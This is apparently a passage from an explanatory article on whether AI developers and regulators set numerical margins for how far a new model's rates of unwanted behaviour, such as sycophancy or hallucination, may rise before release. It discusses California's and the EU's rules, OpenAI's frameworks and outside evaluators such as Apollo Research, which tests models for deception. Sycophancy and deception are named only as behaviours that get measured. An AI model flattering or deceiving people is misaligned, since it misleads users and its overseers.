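The paired comparison shows that the candidate is almost certainly worse, though a reader might dismiss the difference as noise because the intervals overlap. A card would need to print an interval for the difference itself to show whether it is within noise. Even then, "within noise" would mean only that the developer had not detected harm, not that it had ruled harm out. Neither company appears to have published how large a rise in a behavior rate would stop a release.

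### Whether anyone requires a stated margin

No law seems to require developers to state a margin for unwanted behavior. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deal mainly with severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so ordinary sycophancy or hallucination largely falls outside them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit both documents. The framework describes risk assessment as drawing on model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation, experience with other models and monitoring after release.

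California's transparency law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that exceeded a numerical margin in its framework could face legal consequences, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording. The law may therefore discourage developers from committing to numerical margins, even though these are the easiest commitments to check.

The EU code contains something closer to a non-inferiority rule. It requires less evaluation for a model that resembles one already judged safe if its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the safe model's, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, so a higher score is worse. The code does not give a number for "negligible".

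Developers have been more willing to set limits on capabilities than on behavior. OpenAI defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in advance. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz, both GPT-6.2 models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Astra was the company's first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still released the models, but with stronger safeguards. Similarly, a candidate that exceeded a tolerance margin could be required to have extra safeguards and pass another test before release, which would partly address the worry that rigid limits would block good models.

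OpenAI tightened its general process in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case would be a natural place to state and defend a margin, but OpenAI doesn't require the case to include a numerical one.

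Outside assessors can report a regression but generally can't block a release. The GPT-6 Astra card includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Neither group appears to have published a margin that a candidate model must meet. Jackson wants governments to decide whether models are safe enough to release. In the Science Media Centre collection, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield calls for government-led regulation with enforceable boundaries.

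A government that accepted these proposals would still have to decide who sets the margins. For antibiotics, the FDA first set them itself and later told companies to propose and justify their own. A similar rule for language models could require each developer, before evaluating a candidate model, to publish a margin, how it was derived and which test it applies to, without prescribing the same limit for every behavior.
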